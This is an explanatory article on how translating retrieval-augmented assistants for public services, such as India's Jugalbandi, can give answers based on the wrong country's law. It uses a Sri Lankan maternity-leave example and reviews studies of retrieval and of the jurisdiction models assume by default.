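# Wrong-country answers from translating question-answering assistants in public services

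## What is a translating question-answering assistant, and when does it answer for the wrong country?

A translating question-answering assistant is a program that takes a question in one language, looks for the answer in documents written in another, and replies in the user's language. Governments, charities and technology companies have built such assistants for people who cannot read the language their officials write in. The usual design is a translate-retrieve-translate assistant, which translates the question into a pivot language, usually English, finds documents in that language, writes an answer from them, and translates the answer back into the user's language. This last step is called the return translation.

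The answers to many public service questions depend on jurisdiction, meaning the country, state or other authority whose rules apply. Many governments publish their rules in English, so an assistant that translates a question into English before searching can retrieve the wrong government's documents. The user may then get a fluent reply in her own language that describes another country's law.

A language model is a program that has learned to predict the next word from a very large body of text. This training lets it write fluent answers and reproduce many facts, though not all of them correctly. A machine translation system learns from pairs of sentences that mean the same thing in two languages. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) combines a language model with a search. The program fetches passages from a collection of documents, called a corpus, and the model answers from those passages.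 On a podcast from Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, the data scientist Prathamesh Kalamkar explained that a model can draw on what it learned in training or on text its builders supply with the question, and that RAG directs it to use the supplied text.

### One question through Jugalbandi

The best-known assistant of this type is Jugalbandi, which appeared on WhatsApp in India in the spring of 2023 and answered questions about government welfare schemes. Its builders included Thoughtworks; OpenNyAI, a collaborative that works on AI for access to justice; and AI4Bharat, a language-technology centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Microsoft's *With help from next-generation AI, Indian villagers gain easier access* describes an early user, Vandna, an 18-year-old student in the village of Biwan, who typed a question in Hindi about which scholarships she could get.

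A speech-recognition model would first have transcribed her voice note into written Hindi, and a translation model would then have translated it into English. *Making Government Multilingual*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies these models as IndicWav2Vec and IndicTrans, both from AI4Bharat.

For the search, the builders had copied the scheme descriptions from myScheme, the Indian government's welfare portal, and run them through an embedding model, which converts a passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Jugalbandi then converted the user's question in the same way and looked for the closest schemes. Kalamkar favored searching by meaning because villagers and government websites often use quite different words for the same thing. If a question was too broad, the bot asked the user to narrow it. Otherwise it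 offered about five schemes, with a line on each, and let her choose.

OpenNyAI's *Jugalbandi Chatbot*, the project's code page, describes a conversation in stages: working out what the user needs, settling which scheme she means, and discussing that scheme. After each message, an OpenAI language model chose both the reply and the next stage. When Vandna picked a scholarship and asked who was eligible, the model wrote an answer in English from the stored description. The system then translated the answer into Hindi, and if the user had spoken, a text-to-speech model read it out as a voice note. Vandna learned the criteria and which papers she needed, and she applied.

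None of the builders' accounts includes a step that establishes which country the user is in. Jugalbandi hardly needed one because its corpus held only Indian government schemes, which fixed the jurisdiction in advance. But the team soon offered a general version that let any organisation load its own documents. In that version, the jurisdiction depends on which documents the organisation loads and who asks the questions.

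About a month after its introduction in Biwan, Jugalbandi handled only 10 of India's 22 official languages and 171 of roughly 20,000 government programmes (under 1 per cent). Sachin Malhan, co-founder of Agami, the organisation from which OpenNyAI grew, later called government schemes the "demonstrative use case" in another Thoughtworks podcast. It is probably fairest to see the bot as a demonstration.

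The original bot now looks retired. OpenNyAI has labelled its code "deprecated", meaning no longer recommended for use. A notice on the older general code, OpenNyAI's *Jugalbandi*, directs anyone building a full-scale service to a newer toolkit called Jugalbandi Manager. In August 2026, OpenNyAI's public code page listed that toolkit and a companion for designing bots, but no schemes bot. There seems to be no public notice of a shutdown, so the WhatsApp number may still answer. The design itself is still in use. The National Informatics Centre's *e-Gov Products & Services October 2025* advertises Jigyasa, an assistant for Indian government websites, with optional translation through Bhashini, the state language service that Jugalbandi used. myScheme's *Frequently Asked Questions* now include entries on the portal's own AI chatbot.

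Nobody appears to have published a test of how often Jugalbandi was right. *Ecosystem Development for Digital Public Goods*, by Rathi and Banerjee, treats it as a business-school case about funding and dependence on other people's models. The nearest thing to an evaluation is a study of a different assistant. *First Impressions from Comparing Form-Based and Conversational Interfaces for Public Service Access*, by C R, Voora and colleagues, had 15 low-income participants use both myScheme's form-based app and a voice prototype built on RAG. This small study compared interfaces, so it can't be used to estimate Jugalbandi's error rate. Pratyush Kumar of AI4Bharat told Microsoft that the models make errors and that users should flag them.

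### Why builders go through English

The builders use an English corpus mainly because the documents already exist in English. According to Microsoft, English is the language of government and business in India, although only 11 per cent of the population speaks it; some government documents are also in Hindi. A single corpus is also cheaper to maintain. Adding an eleventh language requires speech and translation models for it, but the builders do not have to rewrite the documents for 171 schemes.

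Quality is the other reason. Slides from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, report that language models do worse on the few tests that were not simply translated from English. The size of the gap today is hard to judge, partly because most tests still favor English. Khan (2025), writing for AI4Bharat in *Indic LLM-Arena*, complained that the world's AI benchmarks remain "overwhelmingly English-centric". But translation can also reduce quality. Malhan pointed out that speech and translation tools work best in big languages such as Hindi, which have more training data. For a speaker of a smaller language, a weak translator has to convert both the question sent to the strong English model and the answer it returns.

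Some systems translate questions into languages other than English. *A Machine Translation-Powered Chatbot for Public Administration* (Anastasiou, Ruge and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier European system for public offices in Luxembourg, Denmark and Romania. It detected the language of a question and translated it into German, French, English, Romanian or Danish, depending on the topic and the dataset in use. It then looked up a ready-made answer and translated it back with eTranslation, the European Commission's service. No language model composed the answers, so the system was unlikely to invent anything, but it could still answer for the wrong country. The paper names expatriates as a main source of questions, such as how to apply for residence or import a car, and an expatriate's language is a poor guide to which country's rules apply.

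### Maternity leave in Sri Lanka, India and the United States

Suppose a woman who works in Sri Lanka asks an assistant, in Tamil, how much maternity leave she gets. She does not mention Sri Lanka because it does not occur to her.

Even the correct answer has two versions, which differ in length of leave and in pay. Sri Lanka's Department of Labour, on a page titled *Child Labour*, lists 12 weeks after a live birth for women under the Maternity Benefits Ordinance, and 84 working days for women under the Shop and Office Employees Act. Twelve weeks is 84 calendar days, but the law firm De Saram's *Maternity Benefits in Sri Lanka* (2026) explains that for shop and office staff, weekly holidays, public holidays and the monthly Poya (full-moon) days do not count towards the 84, so someone who works six days a week gets at least fourteen weeks.

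| Law | Leave for a live birth | Pay during leave |
|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka, Maternity Benefits Ordinance | 12 weeks: 2 up to and including the day of birth, 10 after | Six-sevenths of wages |
| Sri Lanka, Shop and Office Employees Act | 84 working days: 14 before the birth, 70 after | Full |
| India, Maternity Benefit Act as amended in 2017; same periods in the Code on Social Security, 2020 | 26 weeks, or 12 for a woman who already has two or more surviving children | Full, at her average daily wage |
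| United States, Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993 | 12 weeks, only after a year with the employer and generally only where it has 50 or more employees | None required |

The Indian and American rows give the statutes as enacted and leave out any later amendments and the laws of individual American states.

An assistant could reach the Indian or American row because its search found that country's documents, or because the model fell back on a default jurisdiction, the one it assumes when a question names none. In either case, the reply is in good Tamil. Tamil is also the main language of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, so an answer meant for Chennai need not sound foreign in Jaffna. The statutes also have similar names. India has a Maternity Benefit Act and Sri Lanka has a Maternity Benefits Ordinance, and a reader would be unlikely to notice the difference after two translations. Even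 the Indian cut for women with two children would seem familiar, since Sri Lanka used to have a similar rule.

The American answer is harder to catch, because its headline number is correct for many Sri Lankan workers. If she asks a colleague on a tea estate whether it is really 12 weeks, the colleague will say yes. But the answer is wrong about pay, and a woman who believes that her leave is unpaid may go back to work early or never claim what her employer owes her. The Indian answer overstates her leave. She could plan to be away for half a year and find that her right to be absent ended after about three months. When Vinod Sankaranarayanan of Thoughtworks weighed the risks of Jugalbandi, he estimated that a wrong scheme would mean "perhaps a few hours wasted", because people check and then come back. That estimate seems fair for a scholarship list, but it is too low for advice that someone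 uses to plan for a birth and her family's income.

The rule she needs exists in Tamil, so the argument that official texts exist only in English does not apply to her. The Parliament of Sri Lanka's *Maternity Benefits (Amendment) Act, No. 15 of 2018* provides that the Sinhala text prevails if the Sinhala and Tamil texts disagree, which implies that there is a Tamil text. An assistant that searches only in English misses it.

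### Which errors count as wrong-country answers

Both wrong answers are jurisdiction mismatches, meaning each relies on the rules of a jurisdiction that does not govern the user's matter. The harm a mismatch does depends a good deal on whether she can see it. If the answer begins with "Under Indian law", she can discard it and ask again. In a silent mismatch, the answer does not say whose rules it describes, so she cannot tell from it that they are the wrong ones.

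A context mismatch is a different failure, in which the answer assumes offices, procedures, customs or risks that do not fit the user's situation. It can occur even when the answer states the law correctly. Suppose the assistant correctly tells a tea-estate worker that she has 12 weeks of maternity leave, then advises her to upload a letter from her private obstetrician to the company's personnel website. That advice might suit a bank employee in Colombo, but the estate worker may have neither the obstetrician nor the website, so it may not help her get her leave.

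Mistranslation and invention can put an equally wrong number on her screen, but they have other causes and need other repairs. The myScheme website carries a warning that automated translation from English "may not be precise". If "84 working days" comes back in Tamil as "84 days", a shop worker loses two weeks or more, even though the assistant found the right law of the right country. Soni and Malik (2023), in *Microsoft-backed group aims to bridge language gap with AI assistant*, reported for Reuters that Jugalbandi could give convincing answers that it had made up. An assistant that told our worker she was due 20 weeks under a "Working Mothers Act" would also be making up its answer, since none of the three countries has such a rule.

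Outdated rules are the easiest to mistake for foreign ones. An older profile of Sri Lanka from the US Social Security Administration lists 84 days of maternity leave for each of the first two births and 42 days for later ones. WageIndicator's *Maternity and Work* reports that Sri Lanka has since repealed the limit based on number of births. An assistant that used the old profile would tell a woman having her third child that she gets about half the leave she is due, even though the profile covers the correct country.

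The difference matters when someone checks an answer. A bilingual reader can find a mistranslation by comparing the reply with its source, an invented rule has no source, and an outdated rule can be identified by its date. The Indian answer passes all these checks; its source is genuine and the translation may be perfect. RAG, which Kalamkar recommends as a control on invented answers, does not prevent this error by itself, because a model that accurately repeats the Indian statute is working as its builders intended.

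## How do translation and search lose the user's country?

The Sri Lankan worker's question contains some evidence of where she lives. She writes in Tamil, and she may use Sri Lankan words or mention a local office. A translate-retrieve-translate assistant can lose that evidence when it translates her question into English, searches for documents, or translates the answer back into Tamil.

### What the English question leaves out

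Suppose a user types the Tamil for "How much maternity leave do I get?" The language makes the United States an unlikely guess, though she could be in India, Sri Lanka, Singapore or Malaysia, which all have large Tamil-speaking communities. The English sentence could have come from anyone. Her choice of words might have narrowed things further, since Sri Lankan Tamil differs from the Tamil of Chennai, but a good translator turns both into the same English.

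The assistant must record that she wrote in Tamil so that it can translate the answer back. In the basic design, though, only the return translation uses that record, and the search receives only the English sentence. A builder could easily pass the language to the search as well. For Tamil this might make matters worse, because India has far more Tamil speakers than Sri Lanka, and a system that inferred the country from the language would pick India.

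Translation can also replace local names with general ones. Suppose she adds that her grama niladhari, the government officer for her group of villages, sent her to the labour office. A translator might reasonably write "village officer". The Indian state of Tamil Nadu has village administrative officers, so the English question now fits India at least as well as Sri Lanka. If she asks whether Poya days count towards her leave and the translator writes "full-moon days", the question loses a word that points almost only to Sri Lanka. Keeping official names would not always help, since India and Sri Lanka each have an Employees' Provident Fund.

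*Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Task* (Ranaldi, Haddow and Birch, 2025) gives an example of a name that went wrong in this way. The question, in Spanish, was who wrote variations on "Campanita del lugar", a Spanish title for "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". The expected answer was Mozart. Campanita is also the Spanish name of Tinker Bell, so Google Translate produced a question about "Tinkerbell of the Place". Four of the five passages retrieved were about Tinker Bell or her creator, J. M. Barrie, and the fifth was about "Jingle Bells", all reasonable matches for the English question. Anyone who asked about a piece by Mozart and got Peter Pan would notice the error, but "village officer" is a correct translation, so nobody would have a reason to check it.

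### Legal terms without an exact counterpart

A better translator would not completely remove this problem. Legal terms name things created by a particular legal system, such as its offices, types of official act and categories of property, and another system may have no exact match. Legal translators then often use a functional equivalent, the term for what does roughly the same job in the other system. They can also keep the foreign word or explain it in a phrase. The functional equivalent is usually the easiest to read, but it brings to mind the other system's rules.

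*Open French Law RAG*, a case study by Mukk, Queffelec and Cargnelutti from Harvard Law School's library, reports that GPT-4 translated *arrêté ministériel*, an order issued by a minister, as "decree". Queffelec, a French legal scholar, considered "ministerial order" more exact. The choice matters because French law also has the *décret*, a different kind of act for which "decree" is a better translation.

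The French word *immeuble* is usually translated as "real estate", which works well enough for a house. But French law can also class a cow as *immeuble* if a farm needs it to operate, and the rules on real estate then apply when someone sells or inherits it. An English speaker who looked up "real estate" would be unlikely to expect this. The Harvard team asked its models, "Can a cow be considered as real estate?" They mostly answered that a cow is movable property and cannot be real estate, which misses the exception.

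A single language can also have several legal vocabularies. German is an official language in the Italian province of South Tyrol, where officials need German names for Italian institutions, but the terms used in Germany or Austria may refer to something else. In *When Language Becomes Law*, Chiocchetti, Ralli and Stanizzi describe how a commission there standardises the German equivalents of Italian terms. Tamil has a similar problem between Jaffna in Sri Lanka and Chennai in India, and translating through English makes it worse. If a Sri Lankan benefit has no well-known English name, the translator may use the name of a similar Indian benefit, which then becomes the search term.

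### Why similarity scores leave out jurisdiction

The search compares the embedding model's list of numbers for the English question with its list for each passage in the corpus. A common score for the match is cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the question's list and p is the passage's. The program multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, which gives q · p. It then divides by the overall size of each list, |q| and |p|, so the score depends on the pattern of the numbers and not on how large they are. A score near 1 means the model places the two texts close together in meaning. The program gives the few highest-scoring passages to the language model.

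This formula doesn't require the passage to come from the right country. If a passage mentions Sri Lanka, the name affects its numbers, as does the rest of the text. But when the question names no country, there is no particular reason for a passage about Sri Lanka to score higher than one about India. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, a 2026 critique of legal RAG, makes the general point that "legal correctness is not a matter of semantic similarity".

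Take a corpus with four passages, and suppose the assistant keeps the best two. The scores in this table are invented.

| Passage | Country label | Invented score | Search without a filter | Search with a Sri Lanka filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-language guide to maternity leave | India | 0.88 | 1st, kept | Excluded |
| Plain-language guide to leave after a birth | United States | 0.85 | 2nd, kept | Excluded |
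| Section of a statute on maternity leave | Sri Lanka | 0.82 | 3rd, dropped | 1st, kept |
| Notice about public holidays | Sri Lanka | 0.41 | 4th, dropped | 2nd, kept |

The Sri Lankan statute ranks below the two guides because it uses "confinement", an old legal word for childbirth, while the guides use everyday words much like hers. A difference of 0.03 therefore determines which country's law she gets. The language model receives the Indian and American passages, probably writes its answer from the better match, and tells her that she has 26 weeks.

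A country filter fixes this by excluding every passage not labelled "Sri Lanka". The statute still scores 0.82, but it now ranks first. The holiday notice ranks second, though a competent model should ignore it. The filter works only if the labels are correct and the assistant has established that she is in Sri Lanka.

The order of the steps matters too. If the program keeps two passages and then filters them, it has none left. *Navigating Global AI Regulation* (Ford, Rane and Leavy, 2026) describes a search system for AI laws and policies from 68 jurisdictions that avoids this problem. When a question names one jurisdiction, the system fetches many more passages than it needs, discards those from elsewhere, and then ranks the rest.

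Keeping three passages instead of two would also include the Sri Lankan statute in this example. But the language model would then receive rules from three countries and a question that mentions none of those countries, so its choice of rules would be a guess.

How often a search returns a similar document instead of the right one depends on the corpus, and the best measurement comes from contracts. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, tested a standard search on 362 non-disclosure agreements, cut into pieces of 500 characters. More than 95 per cent of the pieces the search returned came from the wrong agreement. In the paper's example, the question named the company, Evelozcity, but the search returned the heading of another firm's agreement. The agreements are nearly identical apart from names and dates, and most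 of the pieces don't contain the company's name.

Statutes have the same weakness, though probably to a lesser degree. An Act may name its country in the title and then refer only to "every woman" and "the employer" for twenty pages. Reuter and colleagues put a summary of about 150 characters, written by a language model, in front of every piece of a document. This roughly halved the share of retrieved pieces that came from the wrong document across four sets of contracts and privacy policies. A builder could similarly put "Sri Lanka, Maternity Benefits Ordinance" in front of every piece of that law. That should help when the question mentions Sri Lanka, but our worker's question does not, so the extra words give the right passage little advantage. Reuter and colleagues tested only English documents and no legislation, so their 95 per cent is not an estimate for labour law.

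The Harvard study used a corpus of real statutes from one country. In the autumn of 2023 the team loaded more than 800,000 articles of French law and wrote ten questions of the kind an American without legal training might ask. They put each question to GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, in English and in French, with and without retrieval. Queffelec marked the 80 answers much as she would mark students' work. The search supplied four excerpts for each of the 40 answers with retrieval, and 114 of the 160 excerpts were irrelevant. For a question about the principles of environmental law, the search returned a decree about wine and an order about a recruitment exam for forensic police.

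Mukk and colleagues found that retrieval reduced the number of answers containing made-up material from 23 of 40 to 13 of 40. It also raised the number of completely accurate answers from two to six, but the number of inaccurate ones rose from three to seven. Some of the errors were about where a rule applies. When asked whether it is legal to build a house within a kilometre of the coast, GPT-4 used provisions that apply only in France's overseas territories, and Llama 2 used rules for lakes without identifying them as such. These errors are about as close to a jurisdiction mismatch as a corpus of one country's law allows. Ten questions and one marker are too few for a reliable error rate, and both models are now very old. However, a newer model would still have received the same irrelevant excerpts.

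### When the corpus lacks the right document

If the Sri Lankan statute were deleted from the table, the search without a filter would return the same two passages, with the same scores of 0.88 and 0.85. A reader of the results could not tell whether the statute had ranked just below the cutoff or had never been in the corpus. Mukk and colleagues likewise note from experience that irrelevant results do not show that the corpus has nothing relevant.

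A minimum score alone does not solve the problem either. A builder could tell the assistant to decline whenever the best passage scores below 0.7, and this would catch questions that resemble nothing in the corpus. But the Indian guide scores 0.88, so it passes. With the country filter in place, the only passage left is the holiday notice at 0.41. That is below the minimum, so the assistant can tell her that it has found no Sri Lankan rule on maternity leave.

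Documents can be missing for ordinary reasons. A government may publish a rule only as a scanned image, or a builder may collect only the English texts or only the most popular subjects, as Jugalbandi's builders did when they began with 171 schemes. In Ford and colleagues' corpus of 242 documents, 45 of the 68 jurisdictions had only one document, so losing that file would remove the jurisdiction entirely.

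Their system gave a better response when asked to compare the national AI strategies of Egypt and India. It found plenty on Egypt but only brief mentions of India, so it answered that its sources lacked specific information on India's strategy and that it could not make a full comparison. An automatic judge gave this answer 0.86 out of 1 for faithfulness, the share of its claims that the retrieved passages support, and 0.0 for relevance to the question. A builder who tuned the system to raise the relevance score would make it less likely to report such gaps in its sources. The Indian answer about maternity leave could score well on both measures, because it follows its source and addresses the question.

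The system could detect the gap because the question named India. Our worker's question names no country, so it gives the assistant no sign that one is missing.

Even an accurate statement about the sources can mislead. In one answer from the Harvard study, the assistant said that the excerpts provided did not mention a campsite in France needing an environmental impact study. This was true, but someone planning a campsite could easily take it as a statement about French law.

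Substituting another jurisdiction's rules is sometimes correct. When Ford and colleagues' system has nothing for a member state of the European Union, it uses EU law, which does apply there. Indian law does not apply in Sri Lanka, however similar the two countries' statutes look. The program can distinguish these cases only if someone has recorded which laws apply where.

### How the return translation hides foreign origins

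The English answer may still contain signs that it comes from another country, such as a citation of the Maternity Benefit Act or a mention of dollars. A reader of English could look up the Act and find that it is Indian. The worker reads the answer in Tamil, after translation has changed some of these signs.

Capital letters in English show that "Family and Medical Leave Act" is the name of a particular law. Tamil script has no capitals, so a word-for-word translation can look like a description, "the law on family and medical leave", which any country might have. The abbreviation FMLA would have been easier to spot. Currency is a weaker clue than it seems. India and Sri Lanka both use rupees, so a sum from an Indian benefit scheme would look normal to a user in Sri Lanka.

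*Towards English - Mizo Legal Machine Translation* (2026) offers some evidence on how translation systems treat legal terms. It compares a system's translations into Mizo, a language of north-east India, with a human translator's choices in 230 segments that contained legal terms. In 50 segments (21.7 per cent), the system kept an English word that the human had translated. In 19 (8.3 per cent), it used a Mizo word where the human had kept the English one, for example for "affidavit". An unnecessary English word is awkward, but readers can see it and ask someone about it, whereas a local word in the wrong place gives them no hint that they need to ask.

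In the same study, the system did better on abbreviations and names of statutes than on other legal terms because it could copy them unchanged, which is a reason not to exaggerate the danger. But copying is easy in Mizo because it uses the Latin alphabet. A system that writes Tamil has to respell the name in another script or translate it, so the result for Mizo may not apply to Tamil.

*MILPaC*, a 2023 benchmark for translating legal text into Indian languages, tested IndicTrans, the translator in Jugalbandi. Law students who examined the output found that IndicTrans often mistranslated legal terms. In one Bengali passage it garbled "confidentiality rings", groups of people with access to secret documents in a case. Translation systems have improved since then, but a more fluent translation does not add a country that the English answer never named.

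Sometimes the language model has already removed the signs of which country an answer applies to before translation begins. In *The Cross-Lingual Cost*, Amiraz, Fyodorov and colleagues (2025) print the instructions they gave a model for answering questions in Arabic and English. One instruction was "Do not refer to the passages, just state the information," and another was to write all names in the language and alphabet of the question. Both are sensible ways to get a readable answer, and they did no harm in an experiment that compared answers with a key. In a public service with documents from several countries, they would make it easy for an answer from the wrong country to go unnoticed.

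Models also omit their sources without being told to. In the Harvard study, only nine of the 40 answers produced with retrieval referred to the excerpts.

### What the experiments on translation and search measured

The main experiments in this area compared ways of getting a correct answer across languages. They did not measure how often answers came from the wrong country, and most could not have produced such answers because all the documents came from one country.

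Ranaldi and colleagues compared translating the question with translating the documents, using three sets of general-knowledge questions in several languages. In one method, Google Translate turned the question into English and the system searched English Wikipedia. In the other, the system searched Wikipedia in many languages with the original question, and Google Translate then turned the passages it found into English. On one question set, MKQA, GPT-4o averaged 46.5 per cent with translated questions and 60.4 per cent with translated documents. The smaller Llama 3 model had a similar gap, with 41.4 per cent and 57.2 per cent.

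The gap between the two methods combines the harm from translating the question with the benefit of a larger corpus, because the second method had many more documents to search. This makes it weaker evidence against translation than it appears. Ranaldi and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the expected words. They would have marked a reply about the wrong country as wrong, without recording it separately from other errors.

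Searches that left the question in its original language also returned English documents. For Spanish questions, 86 per cent of the passages were in Spanish, but for questions in Telugu, a major Indian language with a much smaller Wikipedia, 46 per cent were in Telugu and 42 per cent in English. Speakers of languages with few documents may therefore get largely English sources whether or not their questions are translated.

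*Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* (Nguyen, El-Haj and colleagues, September 2026) is closer in subject to the maternity example. The study used 231 questions and a corpus of 953 articles from Vietnam's Labour Code and related legislation, and measured recall at 5, the share of the correct articles that appear among the first five results. English questions scored 0.358 when the system searched the Vietnamese text with them directly and 0.394 when it first translated them into Vietnamese. The original Vietnamese questions scored almost the same, at 0.396.

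The English questions in that comparison were themselves machine translations of the Vietnamese ones, and translating them back may be easier than translating a question that a foreign worker wrote. Nguyen and colleagues also tested translating the articles into English before the model wrote its answer. This made a difference of 0.012 on an overall quality score from 0 to 1 (95 per cent interval −0.002 to 0.027). They therefore detected no effect of where the translation happens, but they note that this does not prove the placements equal.

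None of this can reveal wrong-country retrieval, because every article in the corpus is Vietnamese and the search could not return another country's law. The translation also helps the search, since it is into the language of the statute that applies. Our worker's assistant instead translates her question out of a language in which Sri Lanka publishes its law and into English, which Sri Lanka shares with India and the United States.

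The scoring had a smaller version of the same problem. The answer key listed article numbers but not the laws they came from, so Nguyen and colleagues accepted an article with the right number from any of the 20 laws, decrees and other instruments in the corpus. In one configuration, about a tenth of the successful results counted only because an article outside the Labour Code had a matching number. The researchers report this and show that a stricter rule lowers the scores only slightly. They also warn that a system can retrieve the wrong provision, answer faithfully from it and score well on grounding in its sources.

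Translation did worse in an earlier comparison from Taiwan, but the two methods compared also searched differently. *A Cross-Lingual Statutory Article Retrieval Dataset for Taiwan Legal Studies* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2024) pairs English questions with Chinese statutes to help foreigners living there. On 92 hand-labelled questions, translating the question into Chinese and searching by keyword gave a recall at 10 of 0.188, while an embedding model that handles both languages scored 0.348 without translation. Keyword search needs the exact legal term, so an approximate translation can make it miss the statute entirely.

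Wang and colleagues did better still by having a language model write an imaginary statute that would answer the question, then searching for real statutes that resembled it. With Taide, a model trained further on Taiwanese text, recall rose to 0.455. This method is safe when the whole corpus is Taiwanese, but in a corpus covering many countries it could retrieve the wrong country's law. A model that assumed the question was about India would write something like an Indian statute, and the search would then look for the closest match to that.

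The Arabic-English experiment most clearly shows the risk of translating into English. Amiraz and colleagues took 390 United Arab Emirates laws that exist in both languages and kept each in only one, chosen at random. They generated about 1,600 questions, each also in a random language, and checked whether a passage with the answer appeared among the first 20 results. When the answer was in an Arabic law, search with the embedding model BGE-M3 found it for 92 per cent of Arabic questions but only 56 per cent of English questions. When both the question and the law were in English, it found the answer 86 per cent of the time.

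The embedding model matched English questions to Arabic laws well enough when it searched only Arabic laws. When the search covered both languages, English passages tended to rank above Arabic ones. Retrieving ten passages in each language reduced this problem considerably. If the same thing happens with Tamil, translating the worker's question into English makes a Tamil copy of Sri Lankan law harder to find and gives an advantage to Indian or American documents in English. This study did not include Tamil, and a second embedding model, unlike the first, did badly whenever the question and document were in different languages.

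All 390 laws came from one country, so this part of the experiment could not produce a jurisdiction mismatch. Amiraz and colleagues also ran the test on travel pages from the UAE's foreign ministry, which give visa rules and embassy contacts for many countries. There, a search for one country's visa rules could easily have returned another's. But the team recorded only whether the right passage appeared, and the search missed it for 21 per cent of English questions about Arabic pages. It is unknown how many of those misses brought up another country's page, although anyone with the original results could probably work it out.

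*XRAG* (Liu, Trenous and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can use the documents they receive, without testing the search itself. Each model received a question about recent news, two articles that together answered it, and six others on related topics that did not. In one test, with all the articles in English, GPT-4o correctly answered 62.4 per cent of questions asked in English and an average of 55.5 per cent of those asked in German, Spanish, Chinese or Arabic. Mistral Large fell from 43.3 per cent in English to 18.9 per cent in Arabic. Some of the errors were replies in English to questions in other languages, which a public service would notice quickly. These models date from 2024 and current ones would probably do better.

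Some of the unhelpful articles were about the wrong country. One question asked how much Walmart and Aldi had given to victims of Hurricane Helene in the United States, and the unhelpful articles included one on charity by Walmart Canada and another on Aldi's donations in Gloucestershire, England. A model that included those figures in its total would have made a kind of wrong-country error. Liu and colleagues marked answers only as right or wrong, so their results do not show whether any model did this.

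The closest thing to a count comes from *CanLegalRAGBench*, a 2026 benchmark on Canadian case law. Answers that cited a document but mistook its jurisdiction made up 4 per cent of its listed errors. The list is noisy, since around 60 per cent of the flagged errors turned out to be cases where the automatic judge was too strict. The category also covers a different mistake from the one in our example. It would not include an answer that correctly described an Indian statute as Indian but was given to a woman in Sri Lanka.

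## Which country does a model assume when the question names none?

When a search returns nothing useful, or only passages that name no country, the language model has to rely on its training. For a question about leave or tax, it can pick a country, cover several, or keep to general principles. Two studies from 2026 measured which of these approaches models take. Neither gave the models any documents, so the results show which jurisdiction the models default to without a search to correct them.

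### Sixty topics in English and Chinese

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services. They removed anything that pointed to a place, such as the names of countries, statutes and agencies, which left noun phrases like "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". One prompt, "Paid leave and family leave policies", is close to our worker's question. A bilingual researcher wrote every prompt in both English and Chinese.

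Seven models answered the questions, four from American developers (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). Each model answered under three conditions, which differed in the system prompt, the standing instruction that a builder places before every question. The first condition had no system prompt. The second instructed the model to be a helpful assistant and answer directly and concisely. The third instructed it to "Give only one answer: state your single best response."

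That made 2,520 answers (60 × 7 × 2 × 3), and a person labelled each one by the country whose rules it mainly used. An answer that referred to the IRS, the American tax agency, counted as American even if it never mentioned the United States. The table pools all seven models, using the shares that Wang and Suresh give for the American and Chinese groups. Each row shows percentages of 420 answers.

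| Instruction | Language of prompt | United States | China | Another single country or region | Several countries | General principles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 23.6 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 46.2 | 25.5 |
| None | Chinese | 1.0 | 51.0 | 0.2 | 12.4 | 35.5 |
| Helpful and concise | English | 25.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 28.1 | 45.2 |
| Helpful and concise | Chinese | 1.4 | 45.2 | 0.2 | 9.5 | 43.6 |
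| One answer only | English | 74.5 | 0.7 | 16.0 | 0.5 | 8.3 |
| One answer only | Chinese | 2.4 | 53.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 42.9 |

The one-answer instruction roughly tripled the share of American answers in English, to 74.5 per cent. In Chinese, the share of answers based on China's rules hardly moved, from 51.0 to 53.3 per cent, and many answers still kept to general principles. So models given English prompts usually avoided choosing a country when they could, but mostly chose the United States when they had to choose. Asking for a concise answer did not have this effect, so a builder who wants short replies can probably ask for them without much risk. But putting "your single best response" in the system prompt of a public service is dangerous.

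All seven models leaned the same way under all three conditions, towards China in Chinese and towards the United States in English. The developer's nationality mattered much less than the language. Over the whole experiment, the American models used American rules for 43 per cent of English prompts and less than 1 per cent of Chinese ones. Among these models, the English figure ranged from 25 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 54 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

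When American models had to give one answer, they used China's rules 57.9 percentage points more often in Chinese than in English (95 per cent interval 20.4 to 84.6). The direction of this effect is more certain than its size because there were so few models.

One annotator labelled all the answers without seeing which model had written them. A second annotator relabelled 150 and agreed with the first on 125 (83.3 per cent). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.78. Mistakes at that rate could move the table's percentages by several points, but they could not plausibly create a difference as large as the one between 74.5 and 2.4 per cent.

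The prompts are a bigger limitation. Few people would type "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" into a chatbot, and a bare noun phrase tends to prompt an encyclopaedic overview. A personal question such as "How much leave do I get?" might draw fewer comparisons between countries. But real questions often contain clues to where the person lives. The Chinese prompts also contained a clue, because they used simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. Wang and Suresh do not claim that language alone caused the difference, since the wording also changed in translation and the companies may have added hidden instructions.

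Questions from real users give a lower figure. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put English queries from real chatbot conversations to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An automatic judge found that 9.1 per cent of the time, the answers assumed American laws, institutions or norms when the query gave no sign of a jurisdiction. This rate is hard to compare with Wang and Suresh's because many of the queries, such as one about foods high in protein, have much the same answer everywhere. With web search, the overall rate was 13.1 per cent, and only Gemini improved. Builders therefore shouldn't assume that adding search will remove the American default.

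### LocQA and the measurement of US bias

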